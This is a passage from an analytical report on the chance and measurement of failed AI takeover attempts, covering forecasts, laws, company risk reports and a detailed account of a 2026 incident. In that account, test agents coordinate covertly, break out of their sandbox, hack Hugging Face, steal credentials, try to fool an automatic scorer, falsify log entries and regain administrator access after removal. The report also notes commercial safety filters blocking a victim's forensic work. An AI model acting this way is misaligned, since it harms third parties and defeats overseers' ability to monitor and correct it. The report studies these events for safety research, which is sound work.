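The tree allows for only one attempt. If a failed first attempt always led to exactly one more with the same odds, the chance of a successful takeover would rise from 3 to 5.1 per cent, and the chance of at least one bounded disaster from 2 to 3 per cent. In 0.6 per cent of cases, a successful takeover would follow a bounded disaster. An estimate based only on final outcomes would miss the bounded disaster in those cases.

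The tree also leaves out AIs that attempt a takeover without having schemed. Adding them would require a separate branch with its own split.

### Why expected losses hide the middle branch

Many people compare risks by multiplying the chance of each outcome by the number of deaths it would cause. Suppose a bounded disaster kills a million people and a successful takeover kills all eight billion. With the probabilities in the tree, the bounded disaster contributes 20,000 expected deaths (2% × 1 million) and the successful takeover contributes 240 million (3% × 8 billion), which is 12,000 times as many.

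Leaving out the bounded disaster changes total expected deaths by less than 0.01%, and doubling its probability would make no visible difference. It would have to kill 12 billion people, more than are alive today, to contribute as many expected deaths as the successful takeover. The gap would be wider if the total included people who would never be born after an extinction.

This is a good reason for someone who wants to minimise expected deaths to concentrate on successful takeovers, but it gives little reason to think that bounded disasters are rare. In this example, bounded disasters happen two-thirds as often as successful takeovers. A hospital deciding whether to keep paper copies of its patient records needs to know how often they happen.

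The result also depends on how much harm each outcome causes. If the bounded disaster were a pandemic that killed two billion people, it would contribute 40 million expected deaths, a sixth as many as the successful takeover. If the AI took over without killing anyone, the bounded disaster would account for every expected death. The sum would then understate the danger, because it would not count the permanent loss of human control.

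### Survival stories

Some estimates start from the ways humanity might survive. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe four in *AI Survival Stories*. Scientific barriers might keep AI from becoming extremely powerful, or people might ban the research. If powerful AIs did arrive, their goals might give them no reason to destroy humanity. The fourth way is what the paper calls oversight, where people might reliably detect and disable any AI that did want to destroy humanity.

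The paper treats these as four layers of protection, any one of which is enough to prevent destruction. The chance of destruction is the product of each layer's chance of failing, given that the layers before it have failed. That comes to 6.25 per cent (0.5⁴) if each layer has a 50 per cent chance of working, and about 66 per cent (0.9⁴) if each has only a 10 per cent chance.

Under this scheme, most failed takeover attempts would count as survival through oversight, whether people disable the AI before it does any harm or after it has killed a million people. The category also includes worlds in which people find and disable a misaligned AI that never attempted a takeover.

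The probability of this mixed group can be calculated from the layers. If each layer has a 50 per cent chance of working, there is a 12.5 per cent chance that the first three fail and the outcome depends on oversight. Oversight then works half the time, so humanity survives through it in 6.25 per cent of cases. Another of the paper's examples gives the four layers a 10, 20, 50 and 40 per cent chance of working. This makes the chance of survival through oversight 14.4 per cent and the chance of destruction 21.6 per cent. Neither example includes an estimate of how much harm people suffer along the way.

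A failed attempt could also count under other headings. If it frightened governments into banning further research, humanity would survive because of the ban. Cappelen and colleagues also mention "incredible good luck", in which very powerful AIs try to destroy humanity and fail every time. They don't expect such luck to last, because their estimates cover thousands of years. If each attempt had a 1 per cent chance of getting past every defence, there would be about a 63 per cent chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeded. Many failures would probably come before destruction in such a world, but the final estimate would count only the destruction.

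The paper also distinguishes destruction from a successful takeover. Destruction includes extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices, but not AI rule that leaves people largely free in their private lives. Survival can therefore include both failed takeovers and some successful ones.

According to a footnote, readers who care more about catastrophes that kill millions can replace "P(doom)", the chance of destruction, with "P(gloom)", the chance of such a catastrophe. P(gloom) covers both catastrophes that humanity survives and those it doesn't. If every case of doom also killed millions, subtracting P(doom) from P(gloom) would give the chance of a catastrophe that humanity survives. For example, suppose each of the first three layers has a 50 per cent chance of working, and oversight has a 50 per cent chance of preventing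 destruction but only a 30 per cent chance of preventing millions of deaths. P(doom) would be 6.25 per cent and P(gloom) 8.75 per cent, so the chance of a catastrophe that humanity survives would be 2.5 per cent. The paper doesn't carry out this calculation, and the result would still include disasters unrelated to a takeover attempt.

### Rates from history

All these estimates depend on judgments about events that have never happened. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff tries to reduce that dependence by looking at reference classes, which are groups of past events that resemble the arrival of superhuman AI in some way. These classes include the spread of newly intelligent species, the growth of governments and companies, earlier inventions that might have seemed threatening, and defects in consumer products.

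The results depend heavily on how one defines each class. About half of all large animal species died out shortly after humans reached them, which is a frightening precedent if AI resembles humans. But Freitas-Groff also considers all eight species of great ape, of which only humans are known to have caused such extinctions. The rate averages about 6 per cent across those eight species and about 0.1 per cent across some 450 species of primate.

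The estimated chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how the classes are combined. Freitas-Groff also estimates that superhuman AI would control between 5 and 60 per cent of the resources that humans control now. Neither estimate measures failed takeovers. For example, an AI might control a fifth of the world's resources because people willingly put it in charge of factories, without any takeover attempt or disaster.

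An intermediate step in the estimate gives the figures closest to the middle outcome. Freitas-Groff used a database of AI incidents and counted those classed as critical, meaning that they killed many people or seriously disrupted finance, property, society or politics on a national or global scale, or came close to doing so. About 11 per cent of major AI companies had a reported critical incident. If history ran again with the same rate for each company, the chance of at least one such incident would be about 65 per cent. Both figures are consistent with a sample of nine companies, one of which had an incident, so classifying a single incident differently could have changed them a great deal.

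These incidents don't have to involve an AI that seeks power, and some are near misses. Freitas-Groff uses their frequency only to estimate extinction risk, by multiplying the frequency by the chance that a critical incident kills eight billion people. That chance averages about one in a million, but Freitas-Groff warns that this estimate is very tenuous because none of the statistical curves used to calculate it fit the data. The method doesn't estimate how many incidents would kill a thousand people or a million.

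### An estimate of recoverable disasters

One published estimate, from an entry to a 2023 Open Philanthropy essay contest, gives a separate figure for recoverable disasters. It starts with a 26 per cent chance of a global catastrophe from artificial general intelligence (AGI), assuming people develop AGI by 2070. That starting figure is based on a forecasting website and a model of AI progress. The estimate then divides the catastrophes by whether people lost control of the AI and whether humanity could recover.

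| | People lose control of the AI | People keep control of the AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity can't recover | 5.7% | 6.0% | 11.7% |
| Humanity can recover | 3.3% | 10.9% | 14.3% |
| Total | 9.1% | 16.9% | 26.0% |

(The figures don't always add up exactly because of rounding.)

Of these estimates, the 3.3 per cent figure comes closest to measuring the chance of a bounded disaster. It assumes that AGI arrives by 2070, for which the entry gives a probability of at least 65 per cent. If that probability is exactly 65 per cent, the overall chance of a recoverable catastrophe after a loss of control is about 2.1 per cent, roughly a quarter of the 8.1 per cent from Carlsmith's premises. But the two figures have different thresholds, and a loss of control need not involve a takeover attempt.

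The entry's figure of 22 per cent is the share of all AGI catastrophes in which people lose control and humanity can't recover, although the entry labels it the chance of existential catastrophe "given" loss of control. Humanity can't recover from about 63 per cent of the catastrophes in which people lose control (5.7 divided by 9.1). The other 37 per cent are recoverable, compared with about 64 per cent of the catastrophes in which people keep control. A disaster would plausibly be harder to recover from if an AI was resisting the repairs, but these figures can't confirm that, because they come from the authors' own judgments about each kind of scenario.

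To reach those judgments, they built a tree from four questions: how intense competition is, how fast AI improves, whether one AI dominates, and whether the AIs are aligned. For each combination of answers, they estimated the chance of losing control and the chance of recovering. In reply to a comment, one of them said they could have done better by speaking to at least a few researchers instead of relying so much on published work. The entry covers only global catastrophes, so its 3.3 per cent also excludes smaller failed takeovers, such as one that closes a region's hospitals and kills sixty people.

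## What surveys, laws and company reports count

Suppose an AI attempts a takeover and fails, causing ten billion dollars of damage but no deaths. This is clearly a bounded disaster, with damage about seven times Apollo Research's lower boundary for bounded loss of control and a hundredth of Carlsmith's trillion-dollar threshold. Forecasters, lawmakers and AI companies have chosen other thresholds, mostly without failed takeovers in mind, and many of those thresholds would exclude this attempt or put it in a different category.

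### Forecasts of the worst outcomes

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and experts estimated the chances of global disasters and refined their estimates in teams. About 30 of them were experts on AI.

The tournament had separate questions on catastrophe, in which AI causes more than a tenth of humanity to die within five years, and on extinction, in which AI reduces the population below 5,000. In a post written with the institute, Hadshar gives these median answers.

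| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts considered a catastrophe by 2100 four times as likely as extinction, and the superforecasters five to six times as likely. Subtracting the median for extinction from the median for catastrophe suggests a chance of about 9 per cent (experts) or 1.75 per cent (superforecasters) that AI kills at least a tenth of humanity but leaves more than 5,000 people alive. These estimates are rough, because the difference between two medians needn't equal the median of the individual differences. Some forecasters argued that millions of people live in very remote places and that an AI would have little reason to make the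 effort to kill them, which helps to explain why extinction was considered less likely than catastrophe.

Only some of those catastrophes would be failed takeovers. Others could be successful takeovers, in which an AI killed a billion people and ruled the rest, or attacks by terrorists with an AI's help. Neither figure includes failed takeovers that kill fewer than about 800 million people.

Hadshar lists Carlsmith's estimate of a roughly 14 per cent chance of trillion-dollar damage beside the tournament's forecasts of catastrophe, but warns that the definitions differ. The difference is large, because the tournament's definition of catastrophe requires about 800 million deaths, and a disaster can cause a trillion dollars of damage while killing far fewer people.

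Nobody can yet check a forecast about 2100, so the tournament rewarded people for predicting one another's answers. The fifth of superforecasters who did this best thought catastrophe by 2100 was about 21 times as likely as extinction (1.82 per cent against 0.088 per cent), and the best fifth of AI experts thought it was 12.5 times as likely (3 per cent against 0.24 per cent). These people were less worried about both outcomes and expected a larger share of catastrophes to leave survivors. But the top fifth of experts was only five people, and Hadshar suggests that superforecasters may simply know one another's views well.

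In a follow-up survey, participants made forecasts on the assumption that artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 to 1 per cent, and the experts' from 2 to 6 per cent. Hadshar gives no such figures for catastrophe, so we can't tell whether these forecasters thought more capable AI would cause more disasters of every size or mainly turn survivable disasters into extinctions.

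The tournament's figures are now mainly of historical interest. By mid-2025, 38 of its short-term questions had been settled, and the Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate overall. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* adds that people's accuracy on short-term questions did not correlate with their beliefs about existential risk, so that accuracy can't show which group to trust about 2100.

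A 2023 survey asked AI researchers several differently worded questions about the worst outcomes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes one of them, on the probability that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median of 1,321 answers was 5 per cent and the mean was 16.2 per cent, because some researchers gave much higher figures than most. This question covers successful takeovers better than the tournament's, since it includes those that leave people alive. But a researcher who expected failed takeovers to kill millions, with humanity recovering every time, could have answered zero.

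### Forecasts with lower thresholds

The Forecasting Research Institute has since asked about much smaller disasters in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a repeated survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. In the May and June 2026 round, reported in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, respondents gave the probability that an AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median was 62 per cent for experts, 70 per cent for superforecasters and 35 per cent for the public.

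Experts and superforecasters thought there was an even chance that such an event, if it happens, would come by 2035. The experts' 62 per cent estimate therefore implies a chance of about 31 per cent by 2035 (0.62 × 0.5).

If we value a life at $10 million, as US regulators roughly do, the threshold of 50 deaths is equivalent to $500 million. The threshold for financial damage is 200 times as high. A failed takeover that caused $10 billion in damage but no deaths would therefore not count, even though one that killed 60 hospital patients would.

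Forecasters most often expected the event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by military systems. They less often expected it to come from transport accidents or from people deliberately using AI as a weapon. If an AI broke into hospital networks as part of a takeover attempt, that would probably count as a cyberattack, as would the same break-in by a criminal gang using AI.

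Someone who answers 62 per cent can't consistently put the chance of a failed takeover of this size by 2050 any higher than that, but the true figure could be far lower. If there were at most one such event, and one in a hundred such events were a failed takeover, the chance would be about 0.6 per cent. If one in five were, it would be about 12 per cent. The survey gives no basis for choosing between these shares.

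The panel also estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity, under different assumptions about progress. If AI remains only a capable assistant in 2030, the median expert put the chance at 1 per cent by 2050 and 2 per cent by 2100. If by 2030 AI can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks, those figures rise to 5 and 10 per cent. The contrast with 62 per cent suggests that the experts expect most major AI disasters to kill far fewer than a tenth of humanity.

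Some failed takeovers might appear only in crime statistics. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion of losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, and the median expert expects $70 billion in 2031 if AI progress is rapid, or $46 billion if it is slow. An AI that stole $3 billion to pay for computing power would add to the FBI's total, but the total wouldn't show why the AI stole the money.

A market on the forecasting site Manifold, *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses*, has a threshold of $1 billion in losses or 100 deaths, which is much closer to the one used here. Each death counts as $10 million of damage, so an incident with sixty deaths and $400 million of other losses would qualify. The harm must result directly from what the AI decided, did or produced, and must not have been going to happen anyway. Traders put the chance at 15 per cent by the end of 2025, 45 per cent by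 the end of 2027 and 71 per cent by the end of 2030. Their estimate rises by only two points between the 2028 and 2029 deadlines, then from 55 to 71 per cent between 2029 and 2030, so the exact numbers deserve little weight.

### A panel that rated several levels of harm

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked experts to consider smaller disasters as well as the worst ones. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts took part in a Delphi study, in which people answer anonymously over several rounds and see one another's reasoning between rounds. For each of 24 risks in which they had expertise, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years.

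The survey's top three levels of harm are relevant here. "Substantial" harm meant between 1 and 99 casualties, or a financial loss of $1 million to $100 million. "Severe" meant up to a million deaths, or a loss of $100 million to $10 billion. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, or a loss of at least $100 billion. An attempt that cost $11 billion would fit none of these levels. People who tested the survey thought $10 billion was too low for a catastrophe, so the researchers raised that threshold to $100 billion, but they didn't add a level for losses in between.

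The top level, catastrophic, also groups a pandemic with two million deaths together with an "existential threat to humanity". An expert who expected every takeover attempt to fail after killing millions could therefore give the same answer as one who expected every attempt to succeed.

The study's average estimate of the probability that misaligned AI causes a catastrophe by 2030 was 9 per cent if governments and companies take pragmatic precautions, and 8 points higher if they carry on as usual. Its definition of misaligned AI includes AI that seeks power, but also any AI that acts against its users' goals. One participant gave the example of a coding agent that deletes part of a company's database while trying to complete a task. The participant warned that such a mistake in an aviation database would cause mayhem, even though the AI would not have been trying to take over.

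Another participant expected many AIs with narrow goals, such as maximising profit or running a power grid, and therefore many smaller failures. This expert considered extreme outcomes less likely than with a single superintelligence, which might either be aligned or cause a catastrophe. Soares's argument for a narrow band between harmless AI and unstoppable AI similarly depends on how long the world will contain AIs that can do serious damage but can't take over.

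The Delphi panel's estimates look high beside other forecasts. Under business as usual, it put the chance of catastrophe from AI's dangerous capabilities alone at 21.5 per cent by 2030. The 2026 panel gave at most a one-in-four chance, by 2031, to an AI-driven event of any kind that killed just 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. Part of the difference may be that the Delphi study also counted losses without a death toll or price, such as a global collapse of democracy. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried, and that participants rated only their own fields. They consider their results within a factor of ten of those on forecasting platforms, and cite a Metaculus question about AI causing 1,000 deaths or $200 billion of losses.

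None of these surveys or markets included a question about failed takeover attempts, probably in part because it would be hard to settle. Investigators can count deaths and add up insurance claims, but they might argue for years about whether an AI had been trying to gain control of humanity or only to finish its work.

### Thresholds in law

California's SB 53, a law signed in September 2025 that covers the most advanced AI models, comes closest to this report's definition of a bounded disaster. As signed, it defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident.

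The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The last condition would cover most takeover attempts, but it doesn't require the AI to want power. An agent that escaped its user's control to finish a routine task would also count if it did enough damage.

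Ten billion dollars is far above the law's threshold, but only lost or damaged property counts towards it. Stolen money and wrecked servers should qualify, but cancelled operations and two weeks of late wages might not. A court might also have to decide whether a thousand thefts by copies of one model were a single incident.

Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days of discovering them. One kind of reportable incident is a loss of control that causes the death or injury of even one person. Another is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A harmless failure could therefore enter the official record, though hardly any forecast would count it. From 2027, the office must publish an annual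 summary of anonymised, aggregated information, so readers might not be able to tell whether any incident was a takeover attempt.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is a voluntary code that companies can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it must assess the risk of loss of control, which it describes as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. They must consider power-seeking and the other possible sources of that risk. The code sets no minimum number of deaths or dollars of damage.

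The code also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, as the AI Act defines them. A company has ten days to report a death, fifteen to report serious harm to property, and two to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. If an AI took a country's payment systems offline for a week and engineers then restored them, the disruption might not count as irreversible. The company might still have to report the incident as serious harm to property, or as a serious cybersecurity breach, which has a five-day deadline. Such breaches include a model copying its own weights out of the company.

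### A change of definition

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) is a scientific review by 96 experts, including a panel nominated by 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD. It defines loss of control as a scenario in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with "no clear path to regaining control". The 2026 edition instead counts cases where people can't regain control or can do so only at extreme cost.

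The 2026 wording clearly includes bounded disasters. In "CyberChain Reaction", people eventually regain control of the hospitals and ports from the cybersecurity AI, at a cost that Apollo put at $13.3 trillion. Under the 2025 wording, it would be hard to say whether this was a loss of control, because the answer depends on whether people could see a way to regain control at the time. They might have seen none on the first day but had a plan a month later. Under the 2026 wording, the answer depends on how much the recovery costs, which people can estimate afterwards.

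This also changes what a probability of "loss of control" means. The illustrative tree has a 3 per cent chance of a successful takeover and a 2 per cent chance of a bounded disaster. Only the 3 per cent would clearly count under the old wording. The new wording would raise the figure to 5 per cent if every bounded disaster involved an extremely costly loss of control, although the chance of losing control permanently would be the same. Neither wording would count the separate 5 per cent chance of a harmless failure.

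Ten billion dollars could ruin a company but is only about 0.01% of the world's annual output, so whether it is an extreme cost is a matter of judgment. The AI must also have been outside everyone's control. An incident might not count, whatever it cost, if the developer could have switched the AI off at any time but took two days to notice the damage.

### Risk reports by companies and evaluators

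AI companies also publish assessments of what their own models might do. In 2025, Anthropic released a pilot report on the risk that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would commit sabotage, which it defined as "misaligned autonomous actions that contribute significantly to later catastrophic outcomes". METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low.

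Anthropic examined nine pathways by which a model could help bring about a later catastrophe without causing one itself. A model might hide weaknesses in code for a future model to use, tamper with that model's training data, deliberately do poor safety research, copy itself out of the company, or distort decisions inside a major government. Any of these could be a serious finding even without visible damage, if it made a future catastrophe more likely.

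A failed takeover, by contrast, could do serious damage without contributing to any later catastrophe. If a model escaped, did ten billion dollars of damage and was then completely removed, its actions might even make a later catastrophe less likely by making the company more careful. The definition doesn't measure this damage, though it would surely alarm Anthropic.

The AI's motive matters more in the report than in the surveys and laws. The report covers only actions that are misaligned and autonomous, so it leaves out cases such as a model helping an inexperienced person make a biological weapon. But a misaligned model can be relevant even if its aim is not to control humanity, for example if it does poor safety research for some other reason.

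Anthropic based its case on three general claims about Opus 4. The model was unreliable at complex tasks that needed more than tens of minutes of independent work, it couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on such tasks, and it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations. METR agreed with the first claim and mostly agreed with the other two. The first two are reasons to expect that a takeover attempt by Opus 4 would have failed. They are good reasons to expect that the model would contribute little to a catastrophe, but they don't directly address how much a clumsy attempt would have harmed other people.

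These findings apply to models that are now old. According to METR, by early 2026 agents were completing software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, at least where progress was easy to check. Anthropic published another risk report in February 2026, and METR reviewed its section on the risks of automating AI research.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, covers rogue deployments rather than catastrophes. METR concluded that AI agents inside four leading companies could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, but couldn't hide a large one from an active investigation or keep it running if the company made shutting it down a high priority. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible in the following months.

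METR judged agents' motives mainly by their behaviour in real work and in its own tests, and gave little weight to artificial demonstrations of misalignment. It found that agents cheated on hard tasks, but it found no egregious bids for long-term power. It also assessed agents' means, and found them much weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and anticipating opponents than at engineering. Taylor worries about a similar combination of hacking skill and poor judgment.

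METR's conclusions describe what agents could do and set no minimum for damage. A rogue deployment that an engineer shut down after an hour would be the same kind of event as one that caused ten billion dollars in damage.

### Where a ten-billion-dollar failure would register

The table applies each threshold to the same failed takeover attempt, which costs ten billion dollars and kills nobody.

| Instrument | Threshold | Does the AI's motive matter? | Would the attempt register? |
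|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 tournament, AI catastrophe | More than 10% of humanity dead within five years | No | No |
| 2022 tournament, AI extinction | Fewer than 5,000 people left | No | No |
| 2023 survey of AI researchers | Extinction, or permanent and severe disempowerment | No | No |
| 2026 expert panel, major AI event | 50 deaths or $100 billion | No | No |
| Manifold market | $1 billion, with each death counted as $10 million | No | Yes, if the AI directly caused the loss |
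| Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues | Five levels; "severe" ends at $10 billion | Partly, since misalignment is one of 24 risks | Yes, at the very top of "severe" |
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage or loss | No, though the model's behaviour does | Yes, if enough of the loss is property and it is a single incident |
| EU Code of Practice | No fixed amount | No | Probably, as serious harm to property or a cybersecurity breach |
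| *International AI Safety Report*, 2025 wording | Outside anyone's control, with no clear path back | No | Doubtful, since people regained control |
| The same report, 2026 wording | Outside anyone's control, and extremely costly or impossible to regain | No | Only if $10 billion is an extreme cost and the AI was outside everyone's control |
| Anthropic's 2025 sabotage risk report | Significant contribution to a later catastrophe | Yes, the action must be misaligned | Only if it made a later catastrophe more likely |
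| METR's *Frontier Risk Report* | Agents running without the company's knowledge or permission; no minimum damage | METR assesses it separately | Yes, if it involved a rogue deployment, but not because of its cost |

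## What the incidents of 2026 show

The ten-billion-dollar failure is hypothetical, but in several smaller incidents in 2026, AI agents did break into other organisations' systems. In the largest known case, hundreds of agents worked together for days without their developer's knowledge. None of these incidents is known to have been a takeover attempt, but they are the most direct evidence we have of what AIs do when they have a chance to exceed their instructions, and of how long people take to notice.

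### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI used ExploitGym, a test of 898 tasks, to measure how well its models could hack. Each task gives an AI agent a program with a known security flaw. The agent must use the flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, and submit it as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents with the usual filters against hacking turned off. It intended each agent to work alone, without internet access.

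Many of the tasks were probably impossible, because the flaw gave no way to reach the flag. OpenAI noted in its technical report on the incident that no model had ever solved 198 of them. Those 198 made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another.

Late on 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible found a way to leave messages for other agents in a shared internal system and asked for ideas. METR, which investigated the incident with a researcher from Redwood Research, found that 53 agents were posting within three hours. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. One agent with a large computing budget handed out hundreds of assignments. Nine of the 30 agents that METR picked at random had received work that traced back to that agent.

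About 700 of the agents went on to attack Hugging Face. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran their own code on 41 of its production servers. They gained administrator-level access across several groups of machines less than 13 hours after getting into the first server. They copied private data and four private code repositories, and collected credentials for other services that Hugging Face used.

The known damage was limited. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no sign that the agents had tampered with the models and datasets it offers to the public, although it was still checking whether they had reached any customer data. It rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the credentials and reported the attack to the police. Nobody is known to have been hurt, and the cleanup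 is very unlikely to have cost anywhere near a billion dollars.

### How people found out

The agents had been communicating without permission for two months before the attack, and OpenAI's staff had seen parts of it.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left notes for one another during training and got onto the internet | An OpenAI team saw some of this around 26 May |
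| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to an internal server | A monitoring tool raised an alert, but on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the server until it failed | OpenAI discovered the break-in and took the server offline |
| 7–8 July | Set up new ways to exchange messages | OpenAI had fixed the flaw it knew about and restarted its tests |
| 11–13 July | Attacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the attack and locked the agents out |
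| 16 July | | Hugging Face announced the attack without knowing whose AI was responsible |
| 19 July | Took over part of OpenAI's own research systems | OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm |
| 20–21 July | | OpenAI linked its agents to the attack, told Hugging Face and then the public |

OpenAI's alarm came six days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out, and it concerned a break-in at OpenAI itself. Staff investigating that break-in found stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

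Hugging Face found the intrusion with an AI system that sorts security alerts. It then used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded actions within hours. The safety filters on the commercial models it tried first blocked this work because they couldn't distinguish a victim studying an attack from an attacker, so Hugging Face switched to a model it could run on its own computers. A victim without such a model ready could lose time during a real takeover attempt.

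People deserve only part of the credit for ending the attack. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, and by then all eleven agents that METR identified as the main coordinators were no longer active. METR doesn't know why, though it suspects something outside the agents shut them down. The attack was already fading when Hugging Face cut off the agents' access the next day, so we can't tell how much further they would have got.

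The incidents also show, on a small scale, that containing an AI is different from removing it. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material left over from the earlier break-ins in shared storage and used it to regain administrator access. OpenAI then had to delete 22 administrator accounts that its models had created.

### What the agents were after

The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly in the hope of learning how an automatic scorer worked, according to METR's findings as described in the technology newsletter Platformer. The attack had first looked like an attempt to steal the answers to their test, but within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for every task. They had read the research paper on ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would also read the record of their work and fail any agent that hadn't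 used the intended flaw, so they looked for ways to fool the scorer or interfere with it.

Hundreds of agents broke into another company to get around a check that they wrongly thought the scorer made. OpenAI hadn't set up any such check, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the flags they already had. This fits Taylor's worry about AIs that are good at hacking but have poor judgment.

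METR's evidence about motive comes from the agents' chains of thought, the text a model writes to itself as it works. METR used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the peak of the attack. Of these, 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in finding solutions or the records of earlier attempts. Most had several motives, and when the classifier had to choose a main one, it chose understanding the scorer for about 60 per cent of the agents and finding solutions or records for about 30 per cent. METR did not have time to check these classifications carefully.

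OpenAI's report still describes the agents as looking for solutions. The disagreement matters for designing a better test, but both explanations describe cheating, and neither implies a takeover attempt.

Of the 100 agents, 66 showed a broader interest in obtaining credentials or shared infrastructure. These are useful for almost any goal, which is why theorists expect AIs with very different aims to seek power. These agents seem to have wanted them to improve their test scores. None of the seven kinds of motive in METR's classification was a desire for lasting control over OpenAI or anyone else.

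### What held the agents back, and what didn't

An AI with inhibitions needs a higher chance of success before a takeover attempt looks worthwhile. The Hugging Face agents' inhibitions were weak and uneven. Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical. One refused to take part. Another kept using stolen access but decided not to delete or restart the company's machines. A third noted that the attack was out of scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

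In one case, two agents were working with a group that was breaking into a company's servers. One thought of emailing a researcher to ask for access to a private dataset, using an email account it had found on a machine that agents had broken into. It asked the others for consent. The second agent objected that this would be manipulating a real person, and the first dropped the idea. At least in this exchange, a rule against deceiving individuals had apparently survived training better than a rule against attacking computers.

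METR searched its full set of transcripts for agents that considered telling a human what was going on. It found between three and six, none of which told anyone. One reasoned that reporting exposed credentials wasn't its task, and others saw no easy way to report anything. Their silence shows that developers can't expect AIs to report one another unprompted. Many plans for controlling powerful AI rely on other AIs to raise the alarm, but these agents had no instructions to monitor others, so the transcripts don't show that AIs given that job would fail at it.

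The agents were also surprisingly willing to make sacrifices for the group. Some ran experiments that would almost certainly ruin their chances on their own task, because the results might help others. A few needed persuading. One agent with a very large budget left hesitated to end its run early, but gave in after others urged it to.

The need to share gains, which in theory makes it hard for AIs to form alliances, seems to have mattered little in this attack. About 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of one internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI also sells to the public. Their behaviour is only weak evidence for Hubinger's expectation that very similar AIs will coordinate easily, since OpenAI had trained its models to work in teams and the agents all faced much the same problem. The agents also sometimes failed to coordinate. Some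 ignored agreements about shared files, and one accidentally impersonated another, after which agents started to sign their messages.

### How far to trust the investigation

Three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, which was more than any team could have read in that time.

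The investigators had AI agents do most of the reading, and these agents made mistakes that sometimes took a long time to catch. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model as about 5 per cent of the agents involved in the attack. METR found that they often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about, which may have made its conduct look more innocent than it was. METR didn't notice them lying outright, but it isn't confident that it would have.

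Agents had inserted false entries about their own actions in at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7 per cent. The cases METR found were small, obvious tests meant to deceive the automatic scorer, and METR saw only rare and weak signs of agents trying to hide anything from people. OpenAI writes that no such attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see, but METR found altered entries in the transcripts OpenAI had supplied. The two may be referring to different records, but an investigator can't assume that an AI's logs are accurate.

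OpenAI also set the limits of the inquiry. It covered events only up to 13 July, so it left out the later takeover of OpenAI's own systems. The investigators couldn't question the research model that had led the attack, because OpenAI had locked it away. The inquiry also didn't examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. That is a serious omission for a study of failed takeovers, because although we know fairly well what these agents did for a test score, we know much less about what they would have done with more at stake.

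### Halfway to a takeover?

The incident was remarkable for its scale, but it had small effects. OpenAI calls it the first known case of a group of AI agents carrying out an attack that nobody had authorised. If the agents had been trying to take over the world, the result would count as a harmless failure.

Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's two investigators, drew a much more alarming conclusion. She wrote that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". In typical earlier cases, a single agent had altered a test or opened an answer file, whereas in July more than a thousand agents worked on joint projects that outlasted many of the agents involved.

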